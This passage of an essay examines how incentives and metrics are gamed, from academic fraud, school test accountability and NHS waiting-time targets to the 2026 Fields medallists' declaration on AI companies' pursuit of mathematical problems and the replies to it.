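- predatory journals, which charge authors a fee and publish almost anything
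- paper mills, which write papers and sell places on the list of authors
- citation cartels, whose members cite one another to raise their counts

In 2019, the university with the most mathematicians on Clarivate's list was in Taiwan and did not offer mathematics. In recommendations accompanying its report, the group asks institutions to stop judging mathematicians by counts of papers and citations and to have experts read the work instead. Because academia created these incentives itself, as some mathematicians have since pointed out in the dispute over AI, the report addresses universities and funders as well as authors.

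The report documents the methods well but doesn't measure how common they are, and nobody knows what share of mathematics papers is fraudulent. Specialists can usually recognise a worthless paper in their own field, so the fraud may have done little damage to their knowledge. It does more harm to people who have to rely on paper and citation counts, such as officials dividing funds among subjects they can't judge, and to honest applicants who lose jobs or grants because of it.

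### The signal that could not be gamed

*The Measurement Trap*, an undated essay on the website of the mathematics department at Washington University in St. Louis, advises mathematicians on how to deal with these incentives. It partly defends ordinary metrics, because the need to publish makes people finish their proofs and write them clearly. But it recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake, such as the solution of a long-standing open problem, where "either you solved it or you didn't".

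That was good advice while proofs were scarce. Serious attempts on a famous problem arrived slowly enough for experts to read them, so a false solution rarely lasted. A person who found a correct proof had usually spent years learning the subject, so a hiring committee could take the theorem as evidence of knowledge, judgement and the ability to teach others.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, offer a simple model of how a signal loses its value when claims outrun checking. If R is the number of claims a year, C the effort needed to check one decisively and B the total effort available, the pressure on the checkers is Λ = RC/B. When Λ is at most 1, they can check everything. Above 1, they properly check a share q = 1/Λ and judge the rest by appearances. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

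ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r)

where r compares the variation in the errors of those quick judgements with the variation in true value.

In the model, researchers respond to this by putting a share e of their effort into real work and the rest into making the paper look good. Each researcher chooses e to maximise f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e), where f(e) is the reward for real work and γ is the reward per unit of effort spent on polishing when nobody checks. The table uses invented values, with r = 1, f(e) = 2e − e² and enough capacity to check 100 papers a year.

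| Papers a year | Share checked | Correlation of score with value | Effort on real work if γ = 1 | Effort on real work if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 50% | 0.89 | 75% | 25% |
| 400 | 25% | 0.80 | 63% | 0% |

In the bottom row, the scores still look trustworthy, with a correlation of 0.80, but researchers who gain a lot from polishing no longer have any reason to do real work. You et al. conclude that a journal's good reputation mostly reflects how little pressure it faced in the past. The model is not based on data. It holds the correlation fixed as behaviour changes, although in reality a collapse in real work would eventually affect the correlation too. It also leaves out researchers who care about the truth whatever the rewards.

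Proofs written in Lean are easy enough to check for correctness that Λ stays low, so the essay's claim is stronger than ever on this point. But You and colleagues define a mathematics paper's true value as its correctness and conceptual novelty together, and only people can judge the novelty. For novelty, R has risen sharply while B has stayed about the same.

A solution is also weaker evidence than it once was that the person presenting it has the expertise needed to find it. Liam Price's success with Erdős problems illustrates this, even though nobody gamed those problems. The essay mentions another signal that should stay reliable for longer, which is whether other mathematicians spontaneously build on someone's work. This signal is slower to appear and harder to count, so it is a less tempting target.

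### More papers on fewer topics

AI also raises researchers' counts of papers and citations. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI and checked its classifications against experts' labels. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier than those who did not.

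To measure the range of topics, the team mapped each paper to a point in an abstract space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and compared how widely the points spread. Research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range than other research. Scientists' engagement with one another's work was also 22% lower. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards questions that already have plenty of data, so it speeds up established fields more than it opens new ones.

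If they are right, this is effort diversion, as in the earlier example of the researcher whose proof work became three times as productive. Each scientist gains by moving to where the tool works best, and nobody is responsible for the neglected questions. Some of the gain is surely real improvement, since AI lets scientists answer questions they could not answer before.

The figures for individuals almost certainly overstate what AI did for them. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may adopt new tools sooner and would have published more anyway. The narrowing is small by comparison, and part of it could come from the method, because papers that describe the same AI techniques may be measured as similar even when they concern different questions. If AI papers add to the research that people would have done without AI, their smaller spread doesn't mean that science as a whole covers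 less.

The study leaves out mathematics, and nearly all the papers it covers predate the AI systems that now solve open problems. A mathematician who wanted to publish more would have good reason to choose questions that suit AI provers. A similar study of mathematics would have to look for the questions people stopped asking, which may differ from those where data are scarce.

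## School test scores and hospital waiting times

Published papers can't easily show what researchers stopped doing. Schools and hospitals keep better records of work that earns no reward. Pupils sit some exams that don't affect anybody's pay or promotion, and hospitals record deaths as well as waiting times. Economists have used these records to check whether a target improved the service or only the measured number, and have found examples of both.

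### High-stakes tests in Chicago

In 1996–97 Chicago's public schools attached serious consequences to a standardised test of reading and maths. Pupils in certain grades who scored too low had to repeat the grade, and the district could put a school on probation if too few of its pupils did well. The economist Brian Jacob used individual pupils' records to study the change in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005). Scores rose sharply compared with both Chicago's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities.

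Chicago's pupils also took an Illinois state test that mattered much less to them and their schools, and younger pupils did no better on it after the reform. Jacob compared results on individual questions and concluded that the gains on the high-stakes test came from skills specific to that test and from pupils trying harder on it. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, held some back early, and shifted effort away from science and social studies.

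A real gain in knowledge should have raised pupils' scores even on a test that doesn't count. Pupils may not try hard on such a test, so it may understate what they know, but they had just as little reason to try before the reform.

The pattern in Chicago also appeared elsewhere. Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* compared state exams with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test with low stakes for schools. In several states, including some with very different exams, scores rose considerably faster on the state's own exam than on the national test.

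### Pupils near the pass mark

The No Child Left Behind Act, a 2002 federal law, judged American schools largely by how many pupils reached a set standard. If the pass mark is 60, a school gains by raising a pupil from 58 to 61 but gets nothing for raising another from 20 to 40.

In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) tested whether teachers responded to this. They took the scores of Chicago fifth graders before and after the law, and of sixth graders around the 1996 reform, and compared the changes for pupils at different levels of earlier achievement. Pupils in the middle improved noticeably. The weakest did not score higher in either subject, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed.

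The study measured scores and had to infer from them how teachers spent their time. A teacher's account in a press report supports the inference. Neal and Schanzenbach (2012) quote it in slides about the work: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The teachers also had to cross off those who would pass if they took the test the next day, which left the pupils in between. The weakest pupils' scores apparently stayed flat rather than falling, so the harm may have been that they missed out on the improvement other pupils made.

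The pass mark causes more of this distortion than testing itself does. C-SAIL, an American research centre on school standards, recommends dividing scores into as many categories as possible and giving more weight to pupils' progress than to their current level. An experiment in India had already tested a similar approach.

### Bonuses for teachers in Andhra Pradesh

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a randomised trial in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for their own pupils' progress. In another 100, teachers could earn a shared bonus for the whole school's progress. The remaining 100 had no bonus.

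Teachers earned a bonus of 500 rupees for each percentage point their pupils' average score in maths and language rose beyond the first 5. A 15-point rise therefore paid 5,000 rupees, when a regular teacher's salary was about 8,000 a month. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's pay. The 5-point threshold applied only in the first year.

The designers knew about the Chicago findings and tried to avoid those problems. Every pupil counted towards the average, so a teacher had no pass mark to aim at. A pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress, which discouraged teachers from keeping weak pupils at home. Outside teams ran the tests, checked the pupils' identities and marked the papers centrally the same day. They found two cases of cheating, both in the second year, and the study excluded those schools or teachers.

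After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead of the others in all four subjects that the researchers tested.

| Subject | Did it earn a bonus? | Advantage of bonus schools, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | yes | 0.27 |
| Language (Telugu) | yes | 0.17 |
| Science | no | 0.11 |
| Social studies | no | 0.18 |

The average gain in maths and language would move a middle-ranked pupil up by about 9 percentile points. Pupils at every starting level gained at least 0.1 standard deviations. The gains were about as large on new questions as on ones teachers could have seen in earlier tests, and they extended to questions that presented familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, which drilling on old papers can't explain.

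Scores in science and social studies seem to have improved as a side effect of gains in maths and language. Once Muralidharan and Sundararaman allowed for each pupil's gains in those two subjects, the bonus made almost no further difference to science and social studies. Pupils who read better could apparently learn more from their other lessons, especially in social studies.

Bonuses have not always worked this well. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite a trial in Kenya where scores rose but pupils lost the gains after the bonuses ended, though the benefits of most educational programmes also fade. Trials in New York and Tennessee found no effect on learning. The Indian trial also tested science and social studies only in grades 3 to 5, and two years may be too short for teachers to find every way of exploiting a formula.

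### Waiting times in the English health service

Long waits for treatment had been a problem in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) for decades. In 2000 the government announced that by March 2001 no patient in England should wait more than 18 months for planned hospital treatment. It then lowered the limit in steps, to six months by the end of 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. Under this system, which critics called "targets and terror", the government published each hospital's performance. Managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs, while successful ones got more freedom to run their hospitals.

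*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the large improvements that followed in the official figures. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only 40% before the government began rating them, and three years later the worst managed nearly 70%.

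Bevan and Hood then collected evidence of how organisations had improved their figures by other means:

- In a third of ambulance services, staff had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. Graphs of these times had a telltale spike at the limit.
- Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until the emergency department could see them within four hours of entering.
- Hospitals drafted in extra staff or cancelled operations during the period when inspectors measured emergency waits.
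- To meet a limit on how long patients could wait on trolleys for a bed, some hospitals put the trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.
- Nine hospital organisations had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

In the worst case Bevan and Hood report, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood call this gaming too, but it is closer to effort diversion, because the hospital falsified no figures and new patients did see a doctor sooner.

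Bevan and Hood's catalogue can't show how common the manipulation was. Much of the evidence came from occasional inspections or anecdotes, because nobody systematically audited the data. The studies they cite found manipulation in 7% to 33% of the organisations examined. The lower figure comes from spot checks that found deliberate misreporting at three of 41 hospital organisations. Bevan and Hood therefore concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

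### England compared with Scotland

Scotland ran its health service under the same general policies as England until 1999, but it didn't adopt England's new system of targets and sanctions. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used this difference to estimate the targets' effects. They compared how waits and other outcomes changed in the two countries between 1997 and 2004, excluding the year Scotland took control of its own health policy. The data included a tenth of England's non-emergency hospital admissions and half of Scotland's.

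| Outcome | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait | 13 days shorter |
| Wait at the 90th percentile | 55 days shorter |
| Wait at the 10th percentile | about 1 day longer |
| Non-emergency admissions | 11% higher |
| Emergency admissions | no significant change |
| Length of stay in hospital | no significant change |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission | 0.33 percentage points lower |
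| Deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack | 2.1 percentage points lower |

Hospitals cut the longest waits by treating more people. There was no sign that they neglected emergencies or sent patients home early, and death rates, if anything, fell.

Much of the relative improvement, however, came from longer waits in Scotland. The regression results imply that the average wait fell by about 4 days in England and rose by about 8 in Scotland. At the 90th percentile, it fell by about 21 days in England and rose by about 34 in Scotland. The full estimate of 55 days is therefore right only if English waits would otherwise have lengthened as Scottish ones did. This is plausible because, as Propper and colleagues point out, waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar path to Scotland's. But other differences between England and Scotland could have affected the results, and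 the targets probably didn't cause the whole fall in heart-attack deaths.

To deal with this, they also compared English hospitals with one another. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of patients on its waiting list whose wait would exceed the target by the end of the quarter unless they were treated. A hospital under heavy pressure (at the 90th percentile) admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one under light pressure (at the 10th). Pressure had no detectable effect on death rates.

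Hospitals under pressure also used the rules to shorten their lists. They could suspend patients who were unfit or unavailable for treatment, which stopped the count of their waiting time, or remove them altogether. The heavily pressed hospital suspended about 70 more patients a quarter than the lightly pressed one and removed about 180 more. Propper and colleagues thought this was probably either better management of the lists or too limited to affect patients' outcomes overall. They acknowledged that some removed patients may never have had hospital treatment, and that the study's measures would miss any harm to those patients.

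Death rates would also miss the harm to the eye patients Bevan and Hood describe, because people rarely die from losing their sight. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. The targets did shorten long waits without increasing deaths on average, but some hospitals manipulated their records and some patients suffered serious harm.

Dimakou, Dimakou and Basso (2015), in *The Asymmetric Effects of Waiting Time Targets in Health Care*, later identified one group of hospitals that treated everybody faster and another that made some patients with short waits wait longer so that it could treat the longest waiters sooner. The health data organisation Dr Foster criticised the wider target system, arguing in a study reported by National Health Executive that an obsession with targets encouraged staff to inflate achievements and hide problems.

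### When a target does harm

Science and social studies lost out in Chicago but gained in Andhra Pradesh, although teachers in both places had incentives to raise scores in reading and maths. The most likely reason is that the Indian schools had more room to improve. A national survey had found that a quarter of India's teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. The bonus didn't noticeably improve attendance, but teachers who were present taught more, and more effectively. In Chicago, a teacher with a full timetable had to take time from something else to prepare students for tests.

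Muralidharan and Sundararaman express this in a version of the multitask model. A teacher spends t₁ hours on good teaching and t₂ on exam drill, and pupils learn H = f₁t₁ + f₂t₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the amounts an hour of each adds. In an invented example, good teaching adds 1 unit an hour and drill adds half a unit. If a bonus makes a hard-working teacher replace four hours of good teaching with four hours of drill, learning falls from 4 units to 2. If it makes another teacher replace one hour of good teaching with four hours of drill, learning rises from 1 unit to 2, because the extra hours more than make up for drill being less effective.

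The unrewarded work may also depend on the rewarded work. A child who can't read will struggle with a history book, so reading lessons help with history. But new and follow-up appointments at an eye clinic compete for the same doctors' time, and seeing a new patient sooner doesn't help someone whose follow-up has been cancelled. In most cases the two kinds of work both help each other and compete, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

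Independent checking explains some of the other differences. Outsiders ran and marked the tests in India, while English hospitals and ambulance services supplied much of the data used to judge them. Bevan and Hood recommend auditing the data and making inspections partly random, so that managers know the rules but can't predict when someone will check. Better auditing would have exposed the false ambulance times, but it wouldn't have helped the eye patients, because the hospital's figures for new appointments could have been accurate.

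Strong incentives seem to encourage both real improvement and manipulation, so they make independent checks more important. The bonuses in India were small, and the worst abuses happened where managers feared for their jobs. But weaker incentives may not bring improvement. Scotland set an "expectation" in 2000 that waits should not exceed nine months, without publishing hospitals' results or punishing failure, and its long waits grew. Wales is a closer comparison because, as Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009) explain in *Naming & Shaming*, it resembled England in policy, hospital organisation and resources before 2001, and afterwards the main difference was what happened to hospitals that failed. Propper and colleagues report that this comparison also showed that the English system shortened waits.

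The English targets had other advantages. Almost everybody agreed that the waits were too long, so staff may have worked harder because they shared the aim. The government announced the targets years ahead and kept tightening them, which gave hospitals a reason to reorganise instead of looking for a quick fix. The government also gave hospitals more money. Propper and colleagues suggest all three as possible reasons for the policy's success, but their study can't separate their effects.

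### A measure that earns nobody a reward

We know Chicago's gains did not fully reflect broader learning only because its pupils also took the state test. In India, the science and social studies tests served as the same check and showed that the gains were broad. In the second year, teachers there knew these tests were coming, but also knew the results wouldn't affect their bonuses.

In 2002–03, official figures from 139 of England's 158 hospital organisations showed that 90% of emergency department patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed reported being seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, so the gap doesn't measure cheating precisely. But the survey figure rose by 8 percentage points, compared with 6 for the official figure, which suggests that waits had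 become shorter, even if the official figures overstated how many patients hospitals saw in time.

Mathematics has no established measure of this kind. Benchmark scores, solved problems or citations could rise because the mathematics improved or because people shifted their effort towards whatever is being counted. A useful second measure would have to track understanding directly and have no effect on anyone's pay, publicity or promotion.

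To build such a measure, researchers could draw a random sample of recent theorems, some proved by AI and some by people, and wait a year. They would then ask specialists who had not worked on the proofs to explain the main idea of each one in conversation, without AI help, and to say which steps would fail if one of the theorem's assumptions were weaker. Other specialists would grade the answers without knowing whether AI or a person had proved the theorem. Mathematics would resemble Chicago if the number of solved problems kept rising while these grades fell for new theorems, and would look more like Andhra Pradesh if both rose.

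Preparing for the test would take 180 working days of experts' time, before any grading, if three specialists each spent a day on each of 60 theorems. The test would also have to include less famous theorems, because famous ones attract far more explanation. The organisers would do better to publish results for mathematics as a whole than to rank companies or departments. A company that could advertise its rank would have a reason to coach the specialists, and the measure would then become another target.

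## The Fields medallists' declaration and the replies to it

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration calling the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned". Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions, and that the group thought the matter too urgent for wider consultation. The signatories included Pierre Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, and Yu Deng, who had won it seven weeks earlier. By September 16 the declaration's website listed more than 7,200 names.

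Other mathematicians declined to sign the declaration or criticised it. Some of them disagree with the medallists about what mathematics is for, a question no study can settle. Others disagree about what AI is doing to the subject and who is responsible, and evidence from mathematics, science, schools and hospitals helps answer those questions.

### The medallists' argument

The medallists call famous problems "landmarks and lighthouses" by which mathematicians could measure how well they understood their subject. Solving one was "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". Other mathematicians then simplified the new methods through talks and discussions until, ideally, a student could learn the result from a textbook. But the solutions were only a proxy for understanding, and the medallists fear that mathematicians and companies will forget this now that AI can produce solutions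 directly.

The medallists add that companies often announce solutions in a rush, without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. Somebody then has to develop the ideas and connect them to the rest of mathematics. If no mathematicians are willing to do this, they write, ideas from AI "would never become fully alive".

The argument makes five claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
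|---|---|---|
| Understanding is the main goal, and solutions are a proxy for it | value | many mathematicians wanting solutions for their own sake |
| Solving a famous problem reliably brought new insight | fact about the past | famous solutions that taught people little |
| Solving problems in bulk can leave a field barren | prediction | fields that grow after AI solves their main problems |
| Ideas from AI need mathematicians to carry them on | partly fact, partly value | good uses of results that nobody understands |
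| The companies' pursuit of problems does the harm | cause | the same harm arising without the companies |

The medallists state their conclusion more firmly than the claims supporting it. They write that the companies' use of problems as a benchmark "is detrimental to the science of mathematics", but only that mass-produced results "could destroy fertile ground". They give no examples or figures. The signatures don't make up for the lack of evidence, because they don't show which claims each signatory accepts. In July, for instance, Deng described himself as "on the more optimistic side", according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. He expected mathematicians to keep devising theories while AI took over more of the technical details.

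Calling a solution a certain sign of insight also goes too far. Long before language models existed, the computer proof of the four-colour theorem left people wanting one they could understand. *The fall of the theorem economy*, an essay Bessis wrote in April 2026, before the declaration, better explains why the sign was usually reliable. Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning startup, argues that people find theorems so hard to prove that they can make progress only by patiently building new concepts and learning to think with them. A big theorem was therefore strong evidence that somebody had found a good concept. If a system finds proofs in some other way, a big theorem no longer provides that evidence, even if every proof is correct.

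Bessis also described a "nuclear scenario" in which a company releases a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and mathematicians look like sore losers when they object that nobody can understand it. He didn't expect exactly that to happen, but seven months later Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean.

### What mathematicians want from a problem

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, begins with his own attempt, at about 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. One case of the theorem says that two positive cubes never add up to a third. Gowers wrote down successive cubes, took the differences between neighbours, and then the differences between those:

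- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- first differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- second differences: 12, 18, 24
- third differences: 6, 6

He noticed that taking repeated differences of nth powers always leads to a row of the constant n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This got him no closer to Fermat's Last Theorem, but when teachers later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better because he had already played with them. He tells the story in support of the medallists, who stress how much people learn from working on a problem, whether or not they solve it.

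Gowers disagrees with the declaration's claim that understanding is the primary goal of mathematics. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want understanding and value problems as a means to it. He thinks having people all along the spectrum has been good for mathematics, and he doesn't want to tell a large fraction of them, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. OpenAI has given him free and early access to its models, but he says it has never paid him.

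This is a dispute about values, and the medallists' wording obscures the fact that mathematicians' values differ. Litt (2026) says in *A beginning for mathematics* that mathematicians have no consensus on the profession's goals. Some want to solve problems, some treat mathematics as play or poetry, and some want to pass on a love of the subject. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and didn't sign the declaration, also sees no consensus, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A Quanta Magazine (2026) profile presents him as driven largely by wanting to solve hard problems before anyone else. By contrast, Collas (2026) says in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that mathematical work produces human understanding, with theorems as its residue.

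It is hard to tell from behaviour how many mathematicians are at each end, because the rewards for theorems affect what everyone does. In Borjas and Doran's study, Fields medallists moved into unfamiliar subjects far more than similar mathematicians who had not won. This suggests that at least some people who look like committed problem-solvers would do something else if their reputations no longer depended on the next theorem.

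AI solutions can still do harm even if we accept Gowers's spectrum, because people want solutions for different reasons. When AI settles a conjecture, people who want to know whether it is true gain, but those who enjoy finding proofs lose the chance to find one themselves, however good the AI's proof is. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) suggests that nobody would stay in the profession without finding the process itself satisfying. So the people at the problem-solving end may lose the most, as Noga Alon did when he gave up on Erdős's questions, while those who mainly want to understand have more new material than ever.

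Losing a satisfying job is a real harm, but it is different from losing mathematical understanding. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), complains that many recent statements confuse the two. He admits that he fears for mathematicians' jobs too, but he thinks the profession should protect people's ability to understand and explore mathematics rather than keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working.

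### Whether a solved problem leaves anything to learn

The economist Joshua Gans doubts that solving a famous problem destroys anything. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, sums up the declaration as a claim that "the journey is the point", and makes three objections to it:

- People had worked on Navier–Stokes for so long that they should already have had any benefits of the journey.
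- Grigori Perelman, a recluse, solved another Millennium problem in 2002, and mathematicians offered him a Fields Medal instead of mourning the loss of a destination.
- Anybody who thinks they would learn from working on a solved problem can still work on it.

The history of the Navier–Stokes problem counts against the first objection. Martínez-Zoroa began developing his method in a 2021 dissertation, so work on the problem was still producing new ideas five years before OpenAI solved it. The comparison with Perelman is stronger, since mathematicians plainly don't object just because a famous problem has been solved, but it leaves out speed. Perelman solved one problem, whereas OpenAI released results on 372 in a day, and people can't study them as fast as they appear.

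Gans partly withdraws his last objection by conceding that people need the extra motivation of an unclaimed prize. The Erdős problems provide examples both for and against the objection. Alon stopped, but Wouter van Doorn kept simplifying and generalising the models' output.

Bessis offers a more precise version of the medallists' "fertile ground". He calls the unused connections in the existing literature the Overhang. Suppose one mathematician states a problem and another, in a different field, invents a concept that happens to solve it. A third notices the connection and gets the credit. While writing the solution, the third mathematician usually introduces new concepts and questions, which create more connections for others to find. A typical mathematician has read a few hundred papers out of millions, whereas a model can train on nearly all of them, so AI is unusually well placed to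 use up the Overhang. The ground becomes less fertile if AI's solutions create fewer connections than they use up.

The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture contributed to later research, since mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. But Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, notes that some AI results have a "last mile" flavour, meaning they finish a problem after deep recent work by others. Nobody has counted how often each kind of result occurs.

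Litt gave this deliberately gloomy talk in August at a meeting on the future of mathematics that OpenAI hosted. It included some of the few statistics in the debate. The weekly number of new combinatorics papers has risen steeply, with a smaller rise in other areas. Both questions and answers have declined on MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians help one another. Litt looked for signs that people were using AI to answer old questions there and found none. He also describes three groups that produced very similar proofs of a conjecture by Uriel Feige at almost the same time. Two of the groups disclosed that AI had found their proofs.

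These figures show that people are producing more papers and using MathOverflow less, but not that anybody understands less. MathOverflow was already losing users to chat services such as Discord, and a student may learn as much from a good AI answer as from a stranger's answer on the site. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, told Understanding AI that he used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help him. He said that AI now points him to the results he needs, and that he reads them with more motivation.

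### Using theorems that nobody has digested

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the medallists have too narrow an idea of it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, takes thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Experts therefore have to choose what to understand. Nguyen argues that building on a computer-checked proof enlarges the mathematical toolkit.

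Nguyen denies that a result needs people to bring it to life, and for many uses that is right. For example, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis also settles the many theorems that assume the hypothesis, although nobody can yet explain why it is true.

A mathematician who uses a colleague's theorem without studying it can usually ask someone why it works or whether it would hold under a weaker assumption. With an AI proof that no one has worked through, there may be nobody to ask. The methods in a proof are also often worth more than the statement it proves, and people can reuse only the methods they can find. Aaronson has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the ideas in OpenAI's October papers, they could do "all sorts of new things" with them, including some practical ones. He adds that this matters less to anyone happy to let AI models understand and apply the ideas too.

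Bessis describes a case in which a checked proof failed even as a tool. Maryna Viazovska won the Fields Medal for proving how to pack equal spheres as densely as possible in 8 and 24 dimensions. Members of the Mathlib community were several years into a project to write her work in Lean when the startup Math Inc joined in. By Bessis's account, the company drew on the project's insights, went silent, and then announced a finished version of 200,000 lines. The proof was correct, but its definitions and intermediate results were not in a form that others could build on.

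Making such code general and reusable, which Alex Kontorovich calls "canonization", takes a lot of work. Math Inc already had the credit for being first, so there was little reward left for doing this work. Patrick Massot, an expert on formal mathematics, compared the likely result to a radioactive wasteland and advised young people to choose less shiny projects. This case supports the medallists' prediction of barren fields more directly than anything in their own text, but it is only one case, from early 2026. In November, the Riemann hypothesis proof lost more than 99% of its lines within five days, although shorter code isn't necessarily easier to reuse.

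Nguyen also compares difficult theorems to the problem of finding longitude at sea, which once attracted great minds and large rewards. Nobody regrets that satellite navigation has made that skill unnecessary, because it gives sailors the position they wanted. The comparison works if mathematicians only want to know whether a theorem holds. If they want to know why it holds, a certificate that it does is not enough. The analogy depends on one answer to the dispute about values, so it can't settle the argument.

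Nguyen's most original point is that when a celebrated problem turns out to be easy for a machine, people discover that they had misjudged what the problem required. This is true, but they had hoped to learn much more than that.

### Who made theorems pay

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, wrote the other response in Proofs and Prompts. He fully agrees that mathematics is about understanding, which is why the declaration disappointed him. For decades, universities have judged mathematicians by their lists of papers, and journals compete for results. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. He thinks 25 Fields medallists wasted a rare chance to push for different rewards.

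Bessis describes the same system from his own experience. He calls it the honour code of mathematicians, under which they could make a living only from theorems, not definitions. G. H. Hardy dismissed exposition as work for "second-rate minds". Bessis considers his best idea to be a pair of definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. His reputation comes from later using one of them to solve a well-known conjecture. He jokes that the David who solved the conjecture is "a social parasite" on the David who wrote the definitions.

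Bessis thinks the honour code also kept mathematics unusually fair, because judging proofs leaves less room for favouritism than judging whose ideas are interesting.

Research on other incentives supports Doğan's main point, that academia can distort research even without AI. Well before AI could prove theorems, Australia's funding formula encouraged universities to publish many more papers in little-cited journals, and Italian professors cited themselves more when citations began to count towards promotion. But Australia's share of papers in the most cited journals also rose, so a crude reward doesn't necessarily ruin good work.

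Doğan blames the rewards and the medallists blame the companies, but the two may share the blame. In the earlier example of a researcher who divides effort between proofs and explanation, a faster tool for proofs drew effort away from explanation even though the reward stayed the same. The harm in that example required both the old reward and the new tool. Rewards that worked tolerably well for decades can therefore become harmful when the tools change.

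Doğan also thinks it naive to complain that companies have commercial goals, since nobody should have expected anything else. That is a fair criticism of the word "misaligned", which only means that the goals differ. The goals differed ten years ago too, but companies could not then solve mathematicians' problems faster than mathematicians could.

Gans goes further and says that mathematicians set the test themselves. They drew up the Millennium list, offered a million dollars for each problem, and never ruled out computers. A more recent example is First Proof, a set of ten research-level questions for AI that eleven mathematicians released in February 2026. One of them, Martin Hairer, signed the declaration in September. His involvement in First Proof is compatible with signing, because the questions were modest technical ones and the team wanted to find out how AI could help with ordinary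 research. Even so, Bessis thought the companies had to compete once the questions were public, and he feared that newspapers would report a perfect score as the end of human mathematics.

Bessis complained in April, before the Navier–Stokes proof, so Gans is wrong that nobody complained until after it. The Leiden Declaration, which came out of a conference in September 2025, had also listed threats to the values of mathematical research.

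### Whether AI will stay bad at explaining

Doğan also asks why AI would become extremely good at proving theorems but remain bad at explaining them. The medallists don't explicitly predict this, but their argument is much weaker if AI can supply the missing explanations. This is a factual dispute that time will probably settle.

Tsimerman agrees with Doğan. He told Understanding AI that people had first said AI might speak but would never do mathematics, and then that it might win contests but would never do research. He expects AI to do theory-building too, which several of his colleagues still consider safe. He has since joined the safety team at OpenAI, one of the companies the medallists criticise, but he took the job to work on AI safety and says he is pessimistic about mathematics as a profession.

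Past progress makes his prediction plausible, but no program can check an explanation the way it can check the answer to a contest problem. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks the evidence so far fits either outcome. AI has already helped people read difficult proofs. Dana Moshkovitz used it with the Unique Games paper, and Michael Rubinstein used it with the Riemann hypothesis. In both cases, an expert decided what needed explaining.

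Litt assumes for the sake of argument that Doğan and Tsimerman are right, and asks what would be left for people to do. He begins with a machine nobody would value, a computer that proves theorems by applying logical rules to the axioms at random. It would satisfy mathematicians if they only wanted theorems. If they only wanted solved conjectures, it could first list every possible statement as a conjecture, in alphabetical order. Litt then imagines improving the machine until it can identify the questions people care about, answer them, write beautiful explanations and pose deep questions of its own. He argues that even this machine wouldn't by itself produce human understanding, because people would still have to learn what it had found. He therefore expects human mathematicians to be needed more than ever.

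Litt says this conclusion holds only if people continue to value human understanding enough to pay for it. His argument does show that better explanations from AI would not remove the problem of digestion, because each reader would have less work to do but would still have to want to do it.

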